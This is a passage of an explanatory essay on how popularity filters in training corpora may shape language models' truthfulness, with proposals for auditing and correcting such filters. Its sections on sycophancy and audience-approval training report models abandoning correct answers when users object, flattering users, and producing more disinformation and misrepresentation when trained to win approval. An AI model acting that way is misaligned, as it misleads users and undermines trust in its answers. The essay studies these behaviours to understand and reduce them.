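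These scores are also five years old. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) cites a follow-up study in which truthfulness fell with model size, then rose in the largest models. More recent evidence suggests that further training on raw text doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model first sees obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model is then asked about surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and about common misconceptions. A model that goes by what sounds true will do badly. As training went on, models switched back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility instead of steadily improving.

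### Certainty without knowledge

Lin and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a truthful answer, so a model could have scored 100 per cent by giving that answer every time. The best version of GPT-3 instead gave informative answers that were true on 21 per cent of the questions and informative answers that were false on 42 per cent. Two thirds of its informative answers were therefore false, compared with about one in fifteen of the person's.

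Popularity filters could plausibly encourage this habit. On a forum for simple explanations, "I'm not sure" is rarely the top answer. A classifier trained on top answers therefore gets few examples of admitted ignorance, and may favour pages without it. A model trained on those pages would learn to follow a question with a confident explanation. Nobody has measured whether this effect exists or how large it is.

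Researchers need to know what a model had a chance to learn before they can judge whether it should have admitted ignorance. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, criticise earlier tests of honesty for ignoring this. They built a test around Pythia, whose training text is public, and also propose a method that retrieves passages from that text to make a model's answers more honest. The same approach could help distinguish the first two models in the example by showing whether their training text was consistent about lift.

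### Learning which authors to trust

A model trained on text that contains errors won't necessarily repeat them. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model groups the writers of its training text by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. If reliable writers resemble each other, the model can learn a "truthful persona" and answer as one of them would, even where false statements are common.

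Their main evidence comes from training a model called Alpaca on correct answers to some TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining questions, which concerned unrelated facts, its share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automated judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human graders. Training it on false answers lowered the automated score to 10 per cent. A fact about blood types can't teach a model about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general than the model's knowledge of particular facts.

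Part of the gain may be an artifact of the test, in which "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31 per cent.

Joshi and colleagues then tested what the training text must contain. They created artificial authors who wrote sums with invented operators, each of which had a true and a false meaning. In one version, reliable authors used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time for every operator, and unreliable ones at most 20 per cent. A small model trained on these sums could apply the true meaning for a reliable author even with an operator it had never seen that author use. In the other version, the authors who used every operator were each right about only two of the four, and the two mostly differed between authors.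 The text still contained true sums for every operator, but it no longer had a group of reliable authors to learn from. The model now gave false answers even for the author with the best record.

In the first version, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations, whichever author it was imitating. The model seemed to work out both answers and then pick one. If large models do the same, a model that repeats the story of the rejoining air may also contain the correct account, so it is less clear that its mistake is sincere.

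It is also unclear what models internally represent as true. Researchers have found a simple representation of truth inside models, which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes as consistency with most of the training examples. By that standard, an error repeated on most pages counts as true. The paper adds that a more abstract representation of truth, independent of wording, develops later in training.

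### Trust in a random tag

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used Pythia to test whether a model can learn to believe one source more than another.

1. They gave famous people random nicknames. They then trained the model on statements saying who each nickname stood for, mixed with questions and answers about the nicknames. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.
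2. They trained the model on statements about new nicknames, again with both tags but without any questions and answers.
3. They asked the model about the new nicknames.

The model was better at answering questions about nicknames introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent, even though the second step did not reward it. The model had learned in the first step which source to rely on, and this affected what it learned in the second.

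When each tag was right half the time, the model stopped distinguishing between them. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a statement agreed with the answers it had seen. A model can therefore learn the occasional errors of a source that is nearly always right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could similarly learn to treat widespread misunderstandings as true if many texts seem to support them.

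### When a filter removes the clues

Both experiments suggest that a model can learn to discount unreliable text if some visible feature separates it from reliable text. A popularity filter can weaken that feature even while making the corpus more accurate.

For example, suppose that persuasive pages are somewhat more likely to be true, with a correlation of 0.2 in the unfiltered pool, and that the other weights in the earlier popularity equation stay the same. Persuasive writing is then a weak but useful clue to truth. Keeping only the most popular tenth of pages raises mean truth by 0.71 standard deviations, but selection also creates a trade-off between persuasiveness and truth, which lowers their correlation among the kept pages to about −0.02. A model trained on those pages trains on text that is truer on average, but it can't learn from them that persuasive writing is a sign of truth.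 This resembles the experiment in which each tag was right half the time.

The filter could also recreate the conditions of the second version of the arithmetic experiment. If the popular authors it keeps are each right about their own subject but wrong about others, the corpus has no generally reliable group for the model to imitate.

Other clues to reliability would survive the filter. The GPT-3 filter let through reliable and unreliable news outlets at nearly the same rate, so a model could still learn to tell them apart if the text gave some sign of its source. Losing a clue also matters less if few errors remain in the filtered text. The greater harm may come after training, when the model searches the web and retrieves the kind of page that the filter kept out.

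### How models weigh sources in practice

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of web paragraphs that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which side each model took. Adding scientific references to a paragraph or rewriting it in a neutral tone did not make it more convincing, and sometimes made it less so. Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question made it much more convincing. The models, which included GPT-4, are now old. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and told the models to use only the supplied text, so the test shows how models respond to style and relevance, not whether they trust the right publishers.

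In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news outlet gave a different figure and asked again. They chose 132 outlets so that popularity and reliability varied separately. The models changed their answers slightly more when the outlet was popular, with a correlation of 0.07. The correlation with reliability was even weaker, at 0.03. Larger and newer models were better at judging the figures but no better at weighing the sources.

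These models seem to encode more information about outlets' reliability than they use. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each outlet's reliability first, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established set of reliability scores, and their answers then depended more on reliability. The researchers suspect that the models learned to use popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness. That would be reasonable if popular outlets are generally more reliable. Both correlations are also too small to suggest that popularity influences the models much.

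Models can also accept a claim of reliability without checking it. According to *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Google's Gemma adopted a source's wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time when the prompt described the source as right 20 per cent of the time, and 58.6 per cent when the stated figure was 90 per cent. Other models responded much less to the stated figure. Following a source that is usually right can be sensible, so this doesn't show that Gemma trusted it too much.

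It is unclear whether such preferences come from the training corpus. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports how often documents in open corpora mention a news outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". These counts didn't match the models' preferences among outlets, but the phrase is a crude measure and the models' actual training data is secret.

### Agreeing with the user

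The third model in the example is sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) summarises how early researchers blamed training on preference data. Perez and colleagues showed that chatbots echo the views a user expresses. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people, and the models trained to predict their choices, often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer. If the people marking answers can't check them, a convincing wrong answer can earn the same reward as a correct one, and a model can learn to make its errors more convincing.

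Yang and colleagues tested the usual explanation on three small open models with published versions from each stage of training. One was Olmo 3, which was trained on web pages chosen partly because they resembled upvoted explanations. The table gives its sycophancy scores in per cent.

| Test | Raw model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
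| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training. For Olmo 3, siding with the user's opinion rose most in the last training stage, which rewards answers that can be verified.

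This doesn't entirely rule out a role for human approval. Other language models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote much of the text used for instruction tuning. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy in all three models.

The same measure gives some evidence about popular text. Web text and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which is based on Reddit votes, both scored well below instruction data. The Stanford dataset also scored below the other preference data. People who write for a forum are mostly not addressing someone whose opinions they know, so they have less occasion to flatter. The measure covers only agreement and flattery, so popular text could still encourage other kinds of dishonesty.

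Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, disagree with Yang about the raw models. Across 13 versions of models from five families, giving way to an objection was largely absent before instruction tuning and present in every version after it. Raw models often give unstable or garbled answers, so Yang's high scores for them may partly reflect answers that would have changed without an objection. Both studies found that models already give way to objections before preference training begins.

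Honesty here depends mainly on whether a model gives up answers that its internal evidence still supports. Yao and colleagues report that when the user suggests a specific alternative, most of the trained models abandon firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones, so they seem to be deferring to the user more than doubting their answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a milder effect in one 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which switched to the user's answer on 8.5 per cent of science and mathematics questions, and less often when it was confident.

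### Training a model to persuade

If approval can make a model less honest, the effect should be clearest when persuasion is the explicit goal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. The models tried to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A language model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate.

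The researchers tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. In the first, they trained the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. In the second, they trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to shift their opinion the most. The table also compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently.

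| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Accuracy improved in the first row, which is the closest match to a popularity filter. This may be because the persuasive conversations came disproportionately from stronger models, so the weaker models were copying better-informed text. Either way, learning from persuasive text does not necessarily make a model less accurate.

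The most persuasive models made many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. Models that made more claims also got more of them wrong, but the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims than a tactic.

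Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results can't show whether the models contradicted their own internal evidence. The models had also been told to argue a side, as a debater might be.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

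The training had a modest effect. At best, the trained model won 57.5 per cent of contests against the untrained version. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems, and the table shows the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training by the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
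| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose from about 9 pitches to 13. The one exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and more accurate, so winning an audience doesn't always require distortion.

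The paper's summary also mixes results from two training methods. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales from the first method with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from the second. With the first method, that model's deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent.

Real people preferred a trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This reduces the concern about using a simulated audience, at least for sales.

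This experiment comes closer to testing honesty than the political one, because the prompt contained the correct facts. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote that 80 people had died. Missing knowledge can't explain that error, but the model may still have made it by accident, and El and Zou didn't examine the models' internal states.

### Why rewarding outputs has a stronger effect

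El and Zou's first method is a kind of popularity filter, since it trains on the text that an audience preferred. Yet it raised the rates of most problems, while training on persuasive conversations improved accuracy in the political experiment. Strictness doesn't explain the difference, because the two kinds of selection are similarly strict. In the normal model used earlier, keeping the top tenth of a corpus raises the average score by 1.755 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 12 replies raises it by about 1.63.

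The two kinds of selection compare different sets of texts. A page about lift competes for a place in the corpus with pages about elections and football. In the audit of the GPT-3 filter, topic and length strongly affected the scores, so much of the selection depends on features unrelated to truth. Twelve replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation share a topic and a format. They differ mainly in what they claim and how they word it, so selection among them depends mainly on those features.

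Repeating selection by approval also increases its effect. Suppose a model gives the popular but false account of lift 10 per cent of the time, and each round of selection multiplies the odds of that answer by 1.5. Filtering a corpus once would raise the rate to about 14 per cent. Ten rounds, in which the model writes new answers and is trained on the approved ones each time, would raise it to about 87 per cent. Developers usually limit how far such training can change a model, so the real increase would probably be smaller. The effect of a corpus filter doesn't compound in this way unless builders fill the next corpus with text that models wrote for approval.

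A popular page shows the model how one of millions of writers wrote, but a reward also applies to the model's own conduct. If a reward favours agreeing with the user over a correct answer the model could have given, it trains the model to withhold what its internal evidence supports.

### What later training can undo

A little training can change how truthful a model is. Joshi and colleagues got the full improvement on TruthfulQA by training on about 160 of its questions, a fifth of the set. They suggest that this works because the training only has to change which answer the model picks. If so, popular errors that a model learns from its corpus are fairly easy to correct, as long as the corpus also contains the truth.

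Training can make a model less honest just as easily. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes experiments that mixed harmful medical examples into clean instruction data. Even a very small share of these examples made models more dishonest, and reducing the share helped only modestly. But the examples were more consistently bad than upvoted explanations are, and they were introduced late in training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of stray errors in a web corpus.

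Training for honesty can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports attempts to make Chinese Qwen models answer honestly on subjects they normally censor. Training on ordinary chat data, which wasn't designed for honesty, worked well. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers had DeepSeek, another Chinese model, rewrite the answers in that data. The original answers may have taught the models different political values rather than a general habit of honesty.

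Some damage persists, as it did in the models that Xing and colleagues trained on popular tweets. If a filter has removed every correct account of a subject, Joshi and colleagues would expect later training to fail there, because it would have no true answer to bring out. Developers would have to add the missing text or let the model search for it, and the model would then have to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones.

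## How can a popularity filter be tested and corrected?

Corpus builders can test a popularity filter more directly than outsiders can, because they have the pages it rejected. They can compare the accuracy of kept and rejected pages to see how the filter affects the accuracy of the corpus. To measure its effect on a model, they need a training experiment that varies popularity and accuracy independently, and nobody seems to have run one yet.

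### An audit of kept and rejected pages

An audit could follow these steps.

1. Draw random samples of kept and rejected pages. All of them should have passed the ordinary cleaning, because spam among the rejects would make the filter look better than it is.
2. Match each kept page with a rejected page on the same topic and of similar date and length.
3. Pick a checkable claim at random from each page.
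4. Have people check the claims without seeing the votes, the name of the site or whether the filter kept the page.
5. Have other people rate how convincing each page is, without seeing the checkers' verdicts.
6. Compare the two groups on accuracy and on persuasiveness.

Comparing pages matched by subject shows whether the filter prefers accurate ones, but hides any effect of the filter favoring some subjects over others. The GPT-3 filter scored writing about politics well above writing about food. If political pages are less accurate, only an unmatched comparison will show the resulting loss of accuracy. A builder who wants to know the filter's net effect on the corpus should also compare unmatched samples.

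The checkers shouldn't see the votes, because people and models both use such clues. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a test for AI fact-checkers that swaps the "high" and "low" reliability labels on sources and leaves the evidence unchanged. The paper reports that in 49 of 50 comparisons, the models' confidence and decisions to search further responded to the labels as intended. An auditor who uses AI checkers could run the same test with vote counts.

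To measure persuasiveness, asking which of two pages is more convincing is probably better than asking for a score. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rank ten documents by writing style and compared the result with their own ranking. The rank correlation was 0.79 when the model compared pairs and 0.61 when it scored documents one at a time.

People can agree on factual accuracy, at least for simple text. For *SMOL* (2025), a translation dataset, three raters checked each of 584 documents written partly by language models. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.82 to 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raters would probably disagree more about ordinary web pages on diets or vaccines.

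Outsiders can run a rougher audit by rebuilding the filter. *Data Caricatures* recreated the filter for Google's PaLM model from its published description, but had to use Project Gutenberg in place of a book collection that was no longer available. A rebuilt filter may keep different pages from the original, so its results don't strictly apply to the real corpus.

### How many claims to check

Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 pages in each group, with one claim per page, and finds that 70 per cent of the kept claims and 66 per cent of the rejected ones are correct. The standard error of the difference is

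√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 1,000 + 0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 1,000) = 0.021

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 4-point gap, from about 0 to 8 points. So the filter may have made no difference, or it may have made twice the difference observed. An audit of this size would detect a true gap of 4 points only about half the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time, the auditor needs

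(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.34) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,130

pages in each group. If three people spend 20 minutes each on every claim, that comes to 4,260 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. Mistakes raise the cost further. If checkers misjudge a tenth of the claims, right and wrong alike, the 4-point gap shrinks to 3.2 points and the audit needs about 3,500 pages in each group.

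Checking several claims on each page saves reading time, but errors tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* reports on news articles in which annotators labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. At that rate, ten claims from one page provide about as much information as eight from separate pages. The labels are only a rough guide to factual errors, and a page promoting a miracle cure may well be wrong throughout.

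If kept pages are 4 points more accurate than rejected ones, filtering raises accuracy by slightly less than 4 points, because the unfiltered pool includes the kept pages. If the filter keeps a tenth of the pages, it raises accuracy by 3.6 points, from 66.4 per cent for the whole pool to 70 per cent. Accuracy on health or politics could still fall, and an auditor who wants equally firm answers about each of ten subjects needs ten audits of this size.

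### Tracing the pages that a model needed

In its report on a new model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian search company Yandex describes retrieving web pages that helped answer factual questions, confirming that training on them improved the answers, and then looking for them in the corpus. The corpus contained only 35 per cent of these pages. The team had collected and then discarded another 24 per cent, and had never collected the remaining 41 per cent. The filters had therefore removed about two fifths of the useful pages that reached them.

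This shows that a filter can lose a lot of useful knowledge, but not that it prefers errors, because the team didn't trace pages that gave wrong answers. Mohri and colleagues explain why both rates matter. In their simplified model of a large, well-trained language model, the probability of an answer equals that answer's share of the relevant training text. Let p be the share of relevant text that is right, and r the rate at which the filter keeps wrong text divided by the rate at which it keeps right text. After filtering, the probability of the right answer is

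p ÷ (p + (1 − p)r)

The filter helps only if r, the share of wrong text it keeps divided by the share of right text it keeps, is below 1. Suppose 60 per cent of the text on wing lift is right, and the filter keeps 10 per cent of the right text and 15 per cent of the wrong. Then r is 1.5, and the probability of a right answer falls from 60 to 50 per cent. If 95 per cent of the text were right, the same filter would lower the probability only to about 93 per cent. An audit is therefore most useful on subjects where web pages are divided.

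### Four training corpora

The formula leaves out everything else a model learns from text, such as tone and readiness to admit doubt. Testing for those effects requires four corpora: accurate and popular, accurate and unpopular, inaccurate and popular, and inaccurate and unpopular. Each should have the same number of tokens and the same mix of topics and document lengths. A fifth corpus, sampled at random from the pool, would show what happens without selection. Researchers would train several identical models on each corpus.

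The table gives invented truthfulness scores to show how to read the results.

| | Popular | Unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 61 |
| Inaccurate | 44 | 52 |

Here popularity lowers the score by 1 point when the text is accurate and by 8 points when it isn't, which would suggest that models learn popular errors more readily than unpopular ones. If popularity lowered the score by 8 points in both rows, the cause would have to be something other than error, such as a loss of variety or overly short answers.

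The inaccurate corpora also need to contain the same kinds of error. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59 per cent of the probability. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 49 per cent, so it did not favour the correct solution. Popular misconceptions resemble the consistent errors, since thousands of pages repeat the same story about air rejoining behind a wing. If the unpopular pages contained mostly random errors, they would produce a more truthful model even if popularity itself had no effect.

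Krestnikov also found a flaw in a common test for truth. When he compared the correct solution with only one wrong one, the same model seemed to favour the correct one 87 per cent of the time. The model had spread the probability of a wrong solution across many forms, so each one looked unlikely. A test for popular myths should therefore count every common wrong answer, or let the model answer freely.

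The researchers should test three things:

- Truthfulness, on questions where a popular misconception competes with the truth.
- Calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its record. Answers that it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be right about 70 per cent of the time.
- Sycophancy, by asking each question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user.

Researchers should run the tests right after the main training, then again after giving every model the same instruction tuning and preference training. Later training could remove a difference between the models or create one. Even models trained on the accurate corpora will make errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the usual training objectives would lead models to make false statements even if the training text contained none.

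The main obstacle is checking the pages, not computing power. Wettig and colleagues needed about 200 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, so three runs on each of the five corpora would take about 3,000 hours. But if pages average 1,000 tokens, the four selected corpora would contain 120 million pages, far too many to check. A smaller experiment would check pages on a few hundred disputed facts and add them to an otherwise identical corpus. That would show how well the models learn those facts, though the change might be too small to affect their general honesty.

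### Adjusting votes and citations

The easiest correction is to compare each text with others of the same age from the same community, which requires only dates and forum names. For example, a filter could keep the top tenth of links posted in each forum each month, instead of requiring 3 karma everywhere. Old posts and posts in large forums would then lose their advantage.

There seems to be no published test of whether this adjustment makes a corpus more accurate, but the earlier popularity equation can be used to estimate its effect. Suppose the adjustment reduces luck's share of the variation in popularity from 55 to 40 per cent, and persuasiveness still counts twice as much as truth. Keeping the top tenth would then raise mean truth by 0.61 standard deviations instead of 0.53, and mean persuasiveness by 1.22 instead of 1.05. The corpus would be somewhat truer, but the filter would still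 raise persuasiveness twice as much as truth. The adjustment also treats every forum as equally good, so the best-liked posts in a forum for conspiracy theories would pass as easily as those in a forum for physicists. A builder could instead weight forums by their accuracy in an audit.

For scientific papers, software could sort citations by purpose, so that a filter ignores passing mentions and counts criticism against a paper. This would require the full text of every citing paper and work best in fields where authors criticise each other openly. Sorting would remove some rhetorical citations, but not the selective citing that Greenberg found in research on the muscle disease. Many who cited the supportive papers presumably believed the claim, so a classifier would correctly label their citations as support and the imbalance would remain.

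### Rating the facts in a page

A builder can also ignore popularity and have a model rate the content. In 2024, Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and required expertise. They trained a small model to predict GPT-3.5's choices, used it to score a corpus of 260 billion tokens, and trained new models on selections of 30 billion tokens.

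The rating for facts and trivia doesn't measure accuracy. The prompt asked GPT-3.5 which text contained more facts and told it to prefer obscure ones, so a detailed page of false claims could score very well.

The results depended on how strictly the researchers selected pages. Models trained on random text averaged 45.0 per cent over ten tasks. Taking only the pages with the most facts lowered the average to 41.3, while a milder selection for facts raised it to 46.2. Under the milder selection, a page that scored one standard deviation higher than another was about 1.65 times as likely to be included. Mild selection for polished writing left the average at 45.0. This is weak evidence that favouring good style doesn't by itself damage a model's knowledge, though none of the ten tasks focused on popular misconceptions.

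Scoring the corpus took the equivalent of 514 hours on an H100, so the method is affordable. The ratings slightly favoured English, and some pages scored well for educational value merely because they were about schools. When the researchers used the facts and trivia ratings to select a tenth of a set of personal and business websites, they kept 21 per cent of the pages by postdoctoral researchers and 6 per cent of those by people who described themselves as a "mummy".

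Yandex's newer classifiers look for pages with useful factual content. Running the larger one on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU hours. The team first used filters that need less computing, so the large classifier read only about 5 per cent of the corpus. This cut the computing required more than tenfold and kept about 95 per cent of the relevant pages. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, better collection and filtering were among the largest causes of the model's gains on factual questions, along with rewriting facts in varied forms. But the classifiers select for relevance, and a relevant page can still be wrong. Checking every claim against other sources would test truth more directly but take far more work.

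### Labelling sources instead of removing pages

A filter that removes doubtful pages also removes examples of what they look like. The alternative is to keep the pages and label each one with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of training. The model received the address as input but wasn't trained to predict it. For the last 10 per cent, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

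A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent over ten tasks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. The score on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, rose from 35.2 to 38.5. That is encouraging, but the test has only 817 questions and the researchers trained each model once, so a gain of 3.3 points could easily be chance. They also didn't study how much of the effect remains after instruction tuning.

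The addresses also gave some control over the finished model. It scored 60.9 per cent on a set of common-sense questions with a trivia site's address in front of them, and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Coded addresses that hid the site's name also worked, which suggests that addresses help mainly by showing which documents belong together. This fits the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which a model learned to rely on a meaningless tag.

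Each page could be labeled with the number of votes it received, so that a model can learn how much votes indicate about a page. Nobody appears to have tried this, but *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested labels that gave a page's quality score. With detailed scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Scores rounded to three levels made no noticeable difference, so a label of only "popular" or "unpopular" may be too coarse.

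Labels can also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with labels giving some of the grammatical rules behind each text. They then had the models complete texts without labels. Given the first five symbols, a model trained without labels wrote a grammatical continuation 81 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for one trained with detailed labels. Given 25 symbols, the labelled model did slightly better, at 88 per cent against 82. It had come to depend on the labels and needed more text to make up for their absence. This could matter for chatbots, because a short question offers few clues about which kind of source to imitate.

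Crawlers already record web addresses, so collecting them takes no extra work. Reliability ratings are harder to obtain and more open to dispute. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a widely used service, as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. A single rating for a whole site also can't show that the site is reliable on football but unreliable on medicine. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) identifies a central weakness of such ratings, which is that a source's reliability depends on the claim.

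### Forecasting which findings will hold up

For research papers, a filter could use forecasts of whether a finding will replicate. SCORE, a programme that replicated about half of the social-science papers it tested, collected human forecasts in two ways. Groups discussed each claim and then gave estimates, and participants in prediction markets traded on the outcome. The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 76 and 78 per cent for the two methods.

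Those are the best results from several ways of scoring the forecasts. The abstract of *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives medians of 73 per cent for the markets and 68 per cent for the groups. The researchers forecast results for 3,000 papers but could check them against only 37 replications, so each median has a margin of error of about 15 points.

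Even so, these forecasts look far more useful than citation counts. Suppose half of the papers in a pool replicate, and the forecasts are right 73 per cent of the time both for papers that replicate and for papers that don't. A filter that kept the papers with favourable forecasts would keep half the pool, and 73 per cent of those papers would replicate. If a citation filter also kept half the pool, about 53 per cent of the papers it kept would replicate, assuming the correlation of 0.08 used earlier.

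Nobody can organise discussions or markets for the 108 million academic documents behind Olmo 3, so a filter would need automated forecasts. SCORE's automated systems failed to tell replicable claims from the rest, but newer ones do better. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* covers 15 teams that forecast 41 replications in health research. Of the fifth of claims that the systems rated highest, 61 per cent replicated, compared with 29 per cent of the fifth they rated lowest. But only eight teams scored better than they would have by answering "50 per cent" every time, even though the analysis used each team's best model. In the previous round, on social science, every team did. The forecasts may have been too high because the earlier claims the systems learned from had replicated more often.

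These forecasts are often too optimistic. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, describes an artificial market that predicted success for all 30 of its test claims, so a filter based on it would have removed none of them. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports that human prediction markets were also too optimistic, although this result was not statistically significant. It proposes a cheaper statistical calculation whose forecasts matched actual replication rates more closely. All of these methods apply only to studies with a measurable result, so they can't help evaluate a Reddit explanation of lift.

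### Filtering less

The last option is to remove very little, since large enough models eventually did better on unfiltered text in experiments by Mohri and colleagues. These used samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on unfiltered text than with any of the five filters tested, including DataComp-LM's. The smallest model did better with most of the filters, however long it trained.

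The researchers then added documents with their words in random order. These harmed small models but helped larger ones once training had gone on long enough, even when there was twice as much scrambled text as real text. Scrambled text still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "Paris" and "France". The researchers suggest that only large models have enough capacity to keep bad text separate from good.

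That explanation applies to text that is recognisably bad. The researchers expect a model to learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if the claim appears often enough in its training data. Persuasive errors are more like that claim than like scrambled words, because a well-written page with a mistake looks much like one without. The researchers' check for factual errors covered four academic subjects, and they acknowledge that models trained on everything may learn some inaccuracies.

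The experiments were also limited because they tested models mainly on how well they predicted three collections of relatively clean text, and included no instruction tuning or preference training. Every model used all its parameters on every token, unlike many current models. The crawl also predates 2023, so it contains little text written by AI.

The researchers estimate that training on the full archive would take 10³⁰ computing operations, and a forecast they cite puts the largest training runs of 2030 at only a tenth of that. With a fixed amount of computing power, filtering still helps. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

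Training on everything doesn't remove the effect of popularity either. The crawl still favours sites that many others link to, and widely copied stories appear many times unless the builder removes the duplicates.
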